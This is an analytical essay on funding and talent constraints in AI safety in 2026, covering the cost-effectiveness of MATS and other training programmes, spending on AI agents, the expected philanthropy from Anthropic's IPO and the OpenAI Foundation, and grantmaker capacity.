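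Research managers may be easier to find, because someone can guide other people's research well without being an outstanding researcher. Each could also make several of the waiting juniors employable. Security specialists are in demand as well. Nearly half of the jobs at leading AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required information-security skills, according to an analysis cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, but very few programmes trained people for such work. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a new paid fellowship for senior security professionals, so this gap may be starting to close.

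The supply of operations staff varies by job. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. They have more trouble finding programme managers, who need to know the field well, and most of all heads of operations. The people available for those posts tend to be either committed juniors or experienced managers with no particular commitment to the mission. An empty post at this level can stop an organisation from hiring anyone else, so one good manager may be worth more to it than several researchers. This looks like a real shortage at present, though employers could ease it by accepting experienced outsiders and teaching them about AI safety.

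Policy organisations need people who know how governments work, and MATS found that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how regulators use their powers. Location, citizenship and security clearance narrow the choice further. In the summer 2026 round, MATS made offers to 3.8 per cent of applicants interested in policy and strategy, compared with 6.4 per cent of those interested in empirical research. (Applicants could choose more than one track.) Yet a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, commented on *New talent is coming to AI safety* that several people in the field had called former government employees too rigid for it. Employers may therefore be dismissing some of the policy staff they need. The evidence is limited, because policy organisations publish almost nothing about their hiring and the fullest public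 survey of their needs dates from 2023.

There is even less evidence about founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* tentatively suggests that the field has too few, but reports finding no solid data, and guesses that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year. Researchers often earn as much as leaders and have higher status, so founders get little reward for the extra risk they take. Muehlhauser also regards founders as scarce, but says that his team finds more of them when it spends more time searching, often outside its own networks. MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders in the autumn. Some potential founders may be among the rejected applicants. Of the 18 experienced professionals in the 2026 interviews, five had spent months on the usual routes before starting to build something of their own, and three more were actively considering it.

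## Can money create more recruits, or replace them?

Donors can change the pool of recruits, which the saturation argument treats as fixed. Their money can train newcomers, fund new organisations to employ people whom existing ones turn away, or raise salaries enough to attract workers from other professions. It can also buy computing power and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so that the same staff get more done. These uses take very different amounts of time to produce results, which matters a great deal to donors who expect decisive developments in AI within a few years.

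### What does training achieve?

In an appeal for donations towards MATS's 2026 programmes, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. He reported that 80 per cent of pre-2025 participants work on AI safety and that 10 per cent have founded organisations or teams. At those rates, MATS spends $51,000 for each person who ends up in the field and $408,000 for each founder.

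Some of these people would have worked on AI safety without MATS, and the more of them there are, the more it costs for each person the programme adds to the field.

| Share of fellows who would have joined the field anyway | Share added by the programme | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | $51,000 |
| 40% | 40% | $102,000 |
| 60% | 20% | $204,000 |
| 70% | 10% | $408,000 |

The cost stays modest unless most fellows would have come anyway. But the table leaves out the time of the volunteer mentors, whom Kidd considers much rarer than strong fellows. It also applies the success rate of past fellows to the next one, someone MATS would otherwise have turned away.

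MATS asked the fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done that winter instead. About 24 per cent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13 per cent independent alignment research with one, and 21 per cent a job at a technology company outside alignment. Fellows could give several answers, so between 24 and 37 per cent might have been doing independent alignment research. If only those fellows would have ended up in the field without MATS, each person the programme adds to the field costs $73,000 to $95,000. That estimate is probably too low, since other fellows could have entered the field later.

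In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment, but more than half of the alumni did not reply. The true share could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the alumni who did not reply worked on alignment, to about 90 per cent, if all of them did. In the same survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that people this keen are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. They may still have needed a mentor, and 72 per cent of alumni rated mentorship as a significant part of what they gained.

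Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, examined 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Donors had put at least $70 million into such programmes. Thomas-Walters points out that placing a fellow in a job enlarges the field only if nobody equally good would have filled the post. If half of the posts would have gone to equally good people anyway, every cost in the table doubles. For junior research posts, which attract dozens of qualified applicants, the share may be higher than half.

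In a 2025 survey on how MATS had helped its alumni, 32 mentioned skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills increase what the field can do, while a better résumé or reference mainly helps one applicant beat another. Such credentials can also save employers a lot of time. MATS treats these answers as evidence of the most it could have achieved, because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

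Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. For the second group, MATS could use the 63 people whom mentors ranked but MATS waitlisted in summer 2026, excluding any who later got a place. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, another training programme, objected that most of the benefit comes from the best two or three people in a cohort, who are never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters answered that those people are also the most likely to succeed without help. The objection matters less for a donor, because an extra donation pays for people near the cut-off.

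Another commenter wanted MATS to choose one cohort partly by lottery. Kidd replied that top mentors would not accept fellows they had not chosen, that the programme's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that the world may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities. These are good reasons not to run a lottery, but they are not reasons against looking up what happened to people MATS rejected in 2023 or 2024. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times. Coefficient Giving has not published these investigations, so small donors can't check whether they answer the question.

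The best published attempt at an answer concerns AI Safety Camp, a much cheaper programme that has never had a grant from a major funder. The research group Arb Research looked up the careers of 101 participants and judged whether those who did more safety research afterwards would have succeeded without the camp. It tentatively concluded that creating new researchers this way was slightly more valuable than funding a typical AI safety project, though this depends heavily on the quality of the researchers and on the reader's views about AI safety. If the conclusion is roughly right, a funder with no good projects left could still spend money on training, but probably without a large gain over the projects it already supports.

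Kidd says the main aim of MATS is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, including some who would have arrived anyway. If a fellow arrives six months sooner, the field gains half a year's work for $40,800, or $81,600 per year of work, not counting the fellow's salary. The typical gain may be smaller, since only 10 per cent of alumni in the 2024 survey said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months.

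A trainee's value also depends on how much of their future work the donor expects to matter. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* models a participant's expected research over a career of up to 60 years. The model gives less weight to later work, allows for the chance that the person leaves, and subtracts what they would have done without the programme. A donor who expects decisive developments in three years should ignore nearly all of that career.

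### Would more organisations help?

New organisations could employ people whom existing ones turn away. Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research, made this argument in 2023. He thought the applicants to its latest hiring round could probably have staffed a handful of new organisations. He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one included people who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He had no solid method for the estimate, and said his argument was biased because he had just founded an organisation himself.

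He thought little would be lost if an organisation failed, because most of its staff would not otherwise have been able to work on AI safety, and they could then apply elsewhere with more experience. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year, or $500,000 to $1.5 million for a group of five. He saw grants to lone researchers as a poor substitute, because people with families or established careers rarely want the risk.

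Critics could reply that the field lacks the supervisors new organisations would need. Hobbhahn answered that many fairly junior people would make good mentors if they tried, and that some capable mentors at large AI companies had little reason to take on newcomers. Both groups could add places for junior staff. But a founder who stops supervising four juniors at one organisation to supervise four at another doesn't increase the total. So a funder considering a new group should ask whom its leaders would otherwise supervise.

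He accepted that few people have both technical judgement and the ability to build an organisation, though he knew many who would join quickly if someone else committed to leading. Funders also had reason to be cautious, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a large early grant, and OpenAI became one of the main developers of the technology that safety donors worry about. Hobbhahn thought this risk was small for most new groups, because training models near the frontier would cost far more money than they would have.

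Apollo's history supports his case. By 2026 Alexander was naming it among the groups that could each absorb another $10 million. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", so a training programme helped to create an employer as well as applicants. Jesse Hoogland gives MATS less credit for Timaeus, the research group he runs. He thinks its line of research would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

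The field has nevertheless grown far more slowly than Hobbhahn wanted. He argued that it should grow tenfold every two years or so. The public counts suggest that it grows by about 40 per cent a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes nearly seven years.

Established groups can also create places. FAR.AI, a research organisation founded in 2022, secured commitments of more than $30 million during 2025. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to take at least 20 fellows annually, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its research staff would then have grown much faster than the field as a whole has. The announcement does not say where the new supervisors will come from.

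Funders have begun to train people who could help start organisations. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* advertises places for junior grantmakers on a team that made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025. These grantmakers may plan new organisations as well as investigate grants.

### Pay and people from other professions

Newcomers to research do not seem to need much more money. MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30 after alumni said they would have come for less, and competition for places still increased greatly over the following years. AI safety also became much better known in that time, so this is weak evidence about the effect of pay. But with so many people applying, a higher stipend would mostly go to people who would have come anyway.

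Pay appears to influence which jobs people want. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, most organisers of university AI safety groups hope to become researchers, partly because technical jobs tend to pay better. Those organisers have some of the field-building experience that employers struggle to find. Paying field-builders as much as researchers might therefore move some people from research, which is crowded, to field-building, which is understaffed. The field would gain no workers, but it could get more done.

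Job security may matter as much as salary. Hobbhahn thought many people at technology companies would join a safety organisation but would not leave a stable job to live on research grants. One former MATS fellow, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, found working on short-term grants "too stressful". A donor could attract more people, without paying more per year of work, by guaranteeing a salary for three years instead of one.

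Senior people cost more to hire. A charity that matched the pay of Anthropic's residency for one professor might also have to raise the pay of its existing senior staff. Kidd's appeal included a plan for a one-to-two-year residency for senior researchers. If it attracts people who can later supervise others, it could be worth far more than the same money spent on extra junior places.

A recruiter can also add people without raising anyone's pay. 80,000 Hours counts 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it was not otherwise considering. The number is small, but it is better evidence than a count of placements because it excludes hires the employer was already considering. Thomas-Walters suggests collecting similar evidence across the field, such as how long posts stay vacant, how often employers advertise them again and why searches fail. If organisations also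 recorded the pay they offered, donors could see whether better-paid posts fill sooner.

Experienced outsiders can also start sooner than trainees. The table compares the share of the remaining time in which each use of money would be productive. The delays are illustrative, and the one for fellows comes from the middle of Kidd's range of 6 to 18 months.

| Use of money | Delay before useful results | Share of time left if decisive developments come in 3 years | Share of time left if they come in 10 years |
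|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced outsider who needs to learn about AI safety | 3 months | 92% | 98% |
| New research fellow | 1 year | 67% | 90% |
| Fellow who eventually becomes a supervisor | 4 years | 0% | 60% |

Some fellows are quicker than this. MATS found that 61 per cent of those who stayed for an extension of one early 2024 programme were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But nobody can train a senior researcher in five months, so a donor who expects only three more years of useful work would do better to look for people who are already senior, even if they cost several times as much as a fellow.

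### Computing power and AI agents

Some trainees already get more money for computing than for pay. In its autumn 2026 programme, MATS gives each fellow a computing budget of $8,000 a month and a stipend of $5,000 a month. The sums are far larger at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices it charges customers. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

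An organisation that spent money at this rate could use a very large donation without hiring anyone. Whether it should spend the money this way depends on how much work the agents would do. OpenAI estimated how often the agents completed the research tasks its staff gave them.

| Task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
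| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may have come from staff learning what to delegate. OpenAI's success charts also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and The Rundown AI reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the group of longer tasks needed human intervention.

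A survey in the same OpenAI report gives a rough idea of what the spending is worth. The median respondent, out of 101, said they would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without them, so ten with agents are worth about 16.7 without them.

Suppose a charity employs ten researchers at a total cost of $200,000 each, then gives each of them agents at the median OpenAI rate.

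| | Annual cost | Work done, in researchers without agents | Work per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten researchers | $2 million | 10 | 5 |
| Added by the agents | $6 million | 6.7 | 1.1 |

The charity's budget has quadrupled, but each dollar spent on agents achieves only about 22 per cent as much as each dollar spent on staff. If the charity could hire more researchers of the same quality at $200,000, it should do that instead. If it couldn't find any, the agents might still be worth buying, provided the donor's funding bar was low enough.

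These figures are very uncertain because respondents were answering a hypothetical question and had no information about cost. OpenAI presumably provides agents to its own staff at less than list price, so they have little reason to economise, whereas a charity would have to choose its uses more carefully. If a tenth of the spending produced half of the benefit, the charity would get 5.6 researchers' worth of work per $1 million, slightly more than it gets from its staff. A small amount of spending on agents may therefore be an excellent use of money, even if additional spending would be a poor one.

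An experiment by METR (2026) suggests how quickly the returns to spending on AI agents can fall. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each further 1 per cent improvement. It then gave several AI agents large budgets and looked for the "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which a person would have achieved as much as the agent and beyond which a person would achieve more. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, although METR spent more than $10,000 in testing them.

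METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent may pick the low apples more cheaply than a person, but more money does not help it reach the high ones, and a second agent finds most of the apples within its reach already picked. Each new problem has its own low apples, so a research group can spend much more than $3,000 on agents if it gives them many different problems.

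The experiment probably understates what a charity could get from agents now. METR's set-up was inefficient, with computing for test runs making up 70 to 90 per cent of most costs. The experiment also measured agents working alone, although people and agents together may do better than either. AI developers have released stronger models since July. The two oldest models in the experiment made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant improvements.

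Someone still has to choose the problems and check the answers. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, eleven times as much as before. The people OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", meaning careless work that looks finished. If a researcher can properly check the output of only four agents, paying for four more will mostly add unchecked work. The shortage of experienced people then limits spending on agents much as it limits hiring juniors.

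This limit probably varies across AI safety. METR chose its contest partly because anyone can check an improvement fairly cheaply by timing the training. Work with a clear measure of success, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave, could use a lot of agent labour. Arguments about the goals of a future AI system are much harder to check, so money for agents may achieve less there until the agents have better judgement.

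Agents do not need years of training, and they are improving fast, so donors have some reason to save money and buy better agents later. In 2023 Hobbhahn argued against keeping a large reserve for the last stage of AI development, because the field would still need people to hire with it. Agents weaken his argument, since an organisation can increase its computing budget in a day. But its staff must already know which research to give the agents and how to judge the results, and donors have to fund their training years earlier.

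## Is AI safety now short of money or short of people?

People in AI safety have changed their answer to this question every few years, usually because a large donor had arrived or disappeared.

### How the answer changed between 2015 and 2024

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and some smaller donors wondered whether the field still needed them. Evan Gaensbauer (2016) replied in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* that estimating a field's room for more funding requires first deciding which groups belong to it. He guessed that the organisations on one published map could have used between $10 million and $25 million in 2016. MIRI, for example, budgeted about $1.8 million a year but had plans to spend up to $6 million.

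Gaensbauer also thought the Future of Life Institute could easily have awarded more than twice as much as it did. A commenter corrected him, explaining that the institute had $5 million for grants and that Open Philanthropy added $1 million because it thought $6 million of the proposals were worth funding. Open Philanthropy would presumably have funded more good proposals if it had seen them. The two disagreed because Gaensbauer was counting promising applicants and the commenter was counting grants that met one funder's bar.

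Around this time, 80,000 Hours told its readers that causes like AI safety lacked suitable people more than money, so a programmer who could do safety research should usually do that rather than earn a high salary and donate part of it. This advice looked even better in early 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had become a source of very large donations. Its grantmakers set a low bar for funding projects, and their money started many of them and encouraged people to join the field. FTX collapsed that November. Some promised grants never arrived, and some groups were afraid to spend money they had received in case they had to return it.

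John Wentworth, in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), reported that AI safety had become short of money. For years grantmakers had told him that they could fund everything promising and still have money left over, but one recent grant round had attracted far more promising applications than it could fund. Wentworth, who was living on a grant himself, concluded that training newcomers made much less sense than before. He warned that his evidence was mostly word of mouth.

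The comments show that the change was uneven. Open Philanthropy staff told one commenter at a conference that they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had raised its bar for grants after FTX collapsed, as a funder would if money were scarce. Newcomers and established groups were also dealing with different funders. According to one commenter's figures, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135, averaging $38,000. An unknown researcher who needed $20,000 depended on the smaller fund, which was running out of money.

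By late 2024 the clearest gaps were in work that Good Ventures would not pay for. Todd's list included research on whether digital minds can suffer, LessWrong and the groups around it, and programmes for secondary-school pupils. Some think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American foundation. As one example of what another $10 million could do, Todd said he would have been happy to see SecureBio, which had received $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, get $1 million.

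### The money at the end of 2026

In May 2026 Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year through Coefficient Giving, in addition to its support for GiveWell. Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom have billions to give. In 2016 Gaensbauer had doubted that more than $1 billion a year would be available in the near future.

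The fortunes now expected to go to philanthropy are much larger. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. The company has put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund and matches employees' gifts of stock, in some cases three to one. Most of the values below come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

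| Source | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | Not legally binding, and the founders may have to hold most of their shares until November 2027 |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
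| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion on 23 November | No timetable for spending |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Depends mainly on the value of OpenAI, whose shares the public cannot yet buy |

These sums change daily. Each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $1.35 billion to the founders' pledge, which is more than Good Ventures expected to spend on AI in all of 2026. A month before the flotation, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same pledge at the last private price. Employees often put donated shares into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on to charities.

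Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Bradley Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep much of its safety research inside the company and use the Public Benefit Fund for other giving, perhaps including help for workers affected by AI. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience" (The Next Web, *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*). Only "AI resilience" resembles AI safety, and the life sciences plans were the most developed. The foundation has also committed $25 billion to similar causes but gave no time frame (Fortune, 2026).

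The foundation is spending faster than it did at first. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation awarded only about $41 million in 2025. It began that year with $14 million and did not acquire its present stake until October. On 4 December 2026 the Chinese news site TMTPost reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million.

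Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that AI fortunes could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy across all causes. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) calls this "napkin math". Ransohoff's upper figure is $100 billion a year, from assets of about $370 billion, so donors would have to give away between 10 and 27 per cent of their wealth each year. American private foundations must pay out about 5 per cent a year, and at that rate these donors would give $18.5 billion. Ransohoff may still be right if they think the next few years matter more than later ones. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

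### How much of it could AI safety use?

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Pierre Chuzeville, 2026) estimates how much of this wealth could reach AI safety each year and compares it with how much the field could use well, given the supply of people. The estimate of available money starts with the value of each fortune and adjusts for when the owners can sell, how quickly they give, and what share they give to AI safety in a strict sense.

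| | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Total funding in 2025 | 0.22 |
| Available in 2027 | 0.41 |
| Available in 2028 and each year to 2035 | 6.84 |
| Usable in 2028 | 0.92 |
| Usable in 2035 | 14.86 |

In Chuzeville's model, the money available rises almost seventeenfold between 2027 and 2028, because both donors become able to sell shares at about the same time. The field's capacity to use the money catches up in 2033. Over the five years before that, $34.2 billion is available and the field can use about $14 billion, leaving a backlog of $20 billion. Chuzeville calls the model a scenario rather than a forecast and asks readers to challenge its assumptions.

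The 2027 figure is plainly too low as an estimate of all the money available, because Chuzeville counts only the Anthropic founders and the OpenAI Foundation. Good Ventures alone expected to grant more than twice that amount in 2026. If Good Ventures keeps giving $1 billion a year, the total rises from $1.41 billion in 2027 to $7.84 billion in 2028, about five and a half times as much. The annual figures also leave out Anthropic's employees, who may start giving in 2027, which would make the jump smaller still.

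Chuzeville's figure of $220 million for 2025 also looks low. Coefficient Giving made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants that year, and about $30 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants went to AI. That would leave at most about $40 million for Coefficient Giving's policy grants and all other funders.

The estimate that the field could use $0.92 billion in 2028 is harder to judge, because it is less than the $1 billion Good Ventures expected to spend in 2026. Good Ventures may be about to waste some of its money, or Chuzeville may have underestimated the field. The two figures may also measure different things. Coefficient Giving's AI grants may include work outside Chuzeville's strict definition, and a three-year grant counts in full in the year a funder makes it. If about 40 per cent of the $1 billion were strict AI safety spending for a single year, and capacity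 then grew by 50 per cent a year, the field could use $0.9 billion in 2028, which is close to the model's estimate.

The assumptions vary across the table. In every version except the published one, capacity grows by 40 per cent a year, which is roughly how fast the field's workforce has grown, judging by the public counts.

| Assumption | Usable in 2028 | Capacity catches up | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
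| Chuzeville's published version | $0.92 billion | 2033 | $20 billion |
| Same capacity in 2028, slower growth | $0.92 billion | 2034 | $26 billion |
| Same as the row above, but half as much new money | $0.92 billion | 2032 | $7 billion |
| Field can already use $1 billion in 2026 | $1.96 billion | 2032 | $13 billion |
| Same as the row above, but Good Ventures takes up $1 billion of capacity a year | $0.96 billion | 2033 | $18 billion |

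Money exceeds capacity for several years in every version of the model. The size of the backlog depends mostly on how much the new donors give. Chuzeville's figures imply that each year the Anthropic founders would give 4.7 per cent of their pool to strict AI safety and the OpenAI Foundation would give 1.4 per cent of its own. The foundation would then give $3.17 billion a year, about three times the minimum it planned to spend on all four of its areas in 2026. But the founders' pledge was worth over 40 per cent more at the offer price than the $78.3 billion in the model. At the same percentage, they would give about $5.3 billion a year instead of $3.7 billion.

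Capacity also depends on the donor's bar, and one who accepts lower returns could spend far more on computing, for example. Spending beyond capacity might even do harm. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, someone asked how $100 billion a year could slow alignment research down. The reply was that most of the money would go to projects related to alignment in name only. The people running them would soon make up over 90 per cent of the field and set its standards, including those used to award the next grants. Cancer research has made progress despite some waste because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment has no equivalent test.

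This is a good argument against spending $100 billion next year. It is a weaker argument against spending $1 billion or $2 billion, especially if funders choose carefully, which takes grantmakers' time.

### Are grantmakers the limit?

Between 30 and 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, according to a quick public estimate from March 2026. If 50 people had to allocate $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $20 million on average. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

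Coefficient Giving's staff for catastrophic risks grew by about 30 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. If the number of grantmakers worldwide, now 50, grows at the same rate, there will be about 85 in 2028. Each would then have to give out $80 million a year to distribute Chuzeville's $6.84 billion. A grantmaker could do that by renewing a few very large grants, but probably not by finding dozens of new projects.

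Marcus Abramovitch doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers. With 50 grantmakers, his estimate of 1,400 AI safety workers comes to 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, that is fewer than three organisations each. Many of the workers are also at companies or government bodies that need no grants. He also thought that renewing support for an established group like MATS or Redwood Research should take little time.

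A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that the ratio should include everyone who could work on AI safety if they had funding, because much of the job is bringing newcomers into the field. Renewals can also take time, because a grantmaker may help a group make an important hire or expand into a new area. One of the grantmaker's colleagues had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of urgent problems in information security and on new programmes to address them.

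Abramovitch accepted that recruiting takes longer than reading applications, but still argued that having money nobody can place does not by itself show a need for more grantmakers. It might mean that some existing grantmakers should do the work themselves. Another commenter thought AI safety had few grantmakers for its number of workers compared with fields such as space technology, where a single application may run to 75 pages and need a specialist to assess it. The commenter added that funders elsewhere commonly use part-time outside reviewers.

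The ratio doesn't show what an extra grantmaker would do, so it can't answer the question. Aaron Scher, another commenter, approached it by imagining four situations.

| | Little money | Plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | Grantmakers have to choose carefully, but a small number may be enough | Existing grantmakers could lower their bar, though more of them would help to screen out harmful projects |
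| **Few strong applicants** | Grantmakers should do direct work or raise funds | Grantmakers could create new projects, or leave to do direct work |

Scher thought AI safety now had plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, the value of another grantmaker depends on whether active grantmaking works. Scher expected it to be very hard, because most field-building is, and had not seen strong enough evidence to be confident that it works. Funders might do better to spend more on ordinary field-building.

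Coefficient Giving is partly responsible for the shortage of strong applicants. It closed one of its calls for proposals to give its staff more time for active grantmaking, though it would have preferred to do both. At least one former grantmaker there saw promising proposals wait too long, or fail, because nobody had time to assess them. More reviewers would help those applicants even if Scher is right to doubt active grantmaking. One person who replied to Scher said that legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, whatever their size. A funder that wants to support many small projects therefore needs more staff than one that gives the same amount to a few large groups.

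Muehlhauser wants projects that nobody has proposed, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more independent auditors. He says active grantmaking has had strong success so far, but the public examples are less clear. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the programme that became MATS in 2019, giving $250,000 when some students were already running it as a side project. The grant was an excellent early bet, but it shows the value of spotting a good project more than of inventing one. Answering Scher's question would require a list of the projects that grantmakers initiated, including those that failed, and an estimate of what the founders would have done otherwise.

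Even if active grantmaking works, a new grantmaker is worth less than the sum they move. If the money would otherwise only wait a year, as Muehlhauser says, the hire avoids only the loss from that delay. If a grantmaker places $30 million now, and a dollar granted next year would do 90 per cent as much good as one granted today, the hire is worth about as much as an extra $3 million in grants. If next year's dollar would do only half as much good, the hire is worth $15 million. The hire is also worth more if the backlog lasts. At a loss of 10 per cent a year, $30 million that waits five years loses 41 per cent of its value, or $12.3 million.

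Any of these sums would easily justify a salary, so the case for hiring good grantmakers is strong. Funders could also release money sooner by investigating grants less thoroughly, and a grantmaker who had recently left Coefficient Giving believed they had already done so over the past year. This may be sensible for small grants with little potential for harm, but it is riskier for grants to the large new organisations that Muehlhauser hopes to create.

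### Giving before the new money arrives

Todd argued in late 2024 for giving at once, because donors would probably cover the field's most pressing gaps within a couple of years. The argument is stronger now that the new donors have been named, though many of them can't yet give. Most Anthropic shareholders may have to wait until 17 May 2027, so other donors have less competition for the best opportunities before then.

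The curve that the Centre for Effective Altruism built on Karnofsky's guess gives a rough idea of the difference. It makes the value of the next dollar proportional to total spending raised to the power of −0.7. If annual spending rose from $1 billion to $7.84 billion, the next dollar would do only 24 per cent as much good as it does today, and a donor who waited until 2028 would have to more than quadruple their money to do as much good as by giving now. If funders held money back and the field spent only $1.92 billion, the next dollar would do 63 per cent as much good, and the donor would need a return of 58 per cent. The curve rests on a guess about a different subject, and it leaves out growth in the talent pool and better AI agents, either of which could make later money more valuable.

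Early gifts can also help the field use the later money. For example, a donor might spend $500,000 on finding a founder and planning an organisation that could use $2 million a year well from 2028 to 2032. If the search succeeds, the organisation uses $10 million that would otherwise have been held for later. Even if that money would have done 60 per cent as much good later, the gain is equivalent to $4 million. With a one in four chance of success, the search is worth $1 million, or twice its cost. But much of the gain disappears if the founder and staff leave similar work elsewhere, because the organisation then adds few people to the field.

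Charities outside AI safety are preparing in the same way. GiveDirectly can use more money than almost any other charity, but the people it helps need mobile phones to receive their transfers. Its chief executive told Pollard that the charity had spent months looking for the main barriers to rapid growth. It has since raised money for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones.

Expanding before expected money arrives is a serious risk. In 2022 groups hired people and made plans because FTX had promised them money, and some of that money never came. The Anthropic founders can still change their minds, and a fall in AI shares would shrink every pool in the table at once. A small group that doubles its staff now in the hope of a grant in 2028 might have to lay off the new hires in 2027. Donors who want a group to expand early should therefore give it enough to cover the new salaries until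 other money arrives.

Todd also saw a case for waiting to donate, because donors may later be able to put very large sums into alignment work that can expand with more funding. But an individual's savings will make little difference if AI fortunes of hundreds of billions of dollars are available for the same work by then.

### Advocacy instead of research

Much of the new money cannot go to politics. Todd pointed out that foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns, and Anthropic says it will not use the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. Individuals can fund both campaigns and lobbying. If large funders support research until the next dollar there does 3 units of good, and the next dollar to a campaign does 5, an individual does more good by giving to the campaign, even if research has done far more good overall.

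Advocacy may also be less short of people than technical research, which depends more on senior supervisors, whom AI safety employers struggle to find. Campaigns can spend money on advertising and opinion polls, and they can hire experienced organisers and lobbyists from other causes. AI companies also fund a good deal of safety research themselves, but they have little reason to fund campaigns that would severely restrict them.

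They do pay for some advocacy, though. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to Canelakes. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all causes in 2025. A donor should therefore ask what a particular campaign lacks. A group that argues for the same laws as Anthropic may have plenty of money, while one that wants to stop the company from building its next model probably won't get any from Anthropic.

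The case for advocacy also depends on how donations are taxed and on the risk of doing harm. American donors cannot deduct political gifts from their taxable income, so for someone who pays tax at 37 per cent, $100 to a campaign costs as much as $159 to a charity. The campaign therefore has to do about 1.6 times as much good per dollar to match the charity. (Gifts to charities that do research or public education on policy are deductible.) Advocacy can also backfire, for example by making AI safety a partisan issue, and more funding would then increase the harm. Failed research usually just wastes money, which is less serious.

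### Evaluators who depend on AI wealth

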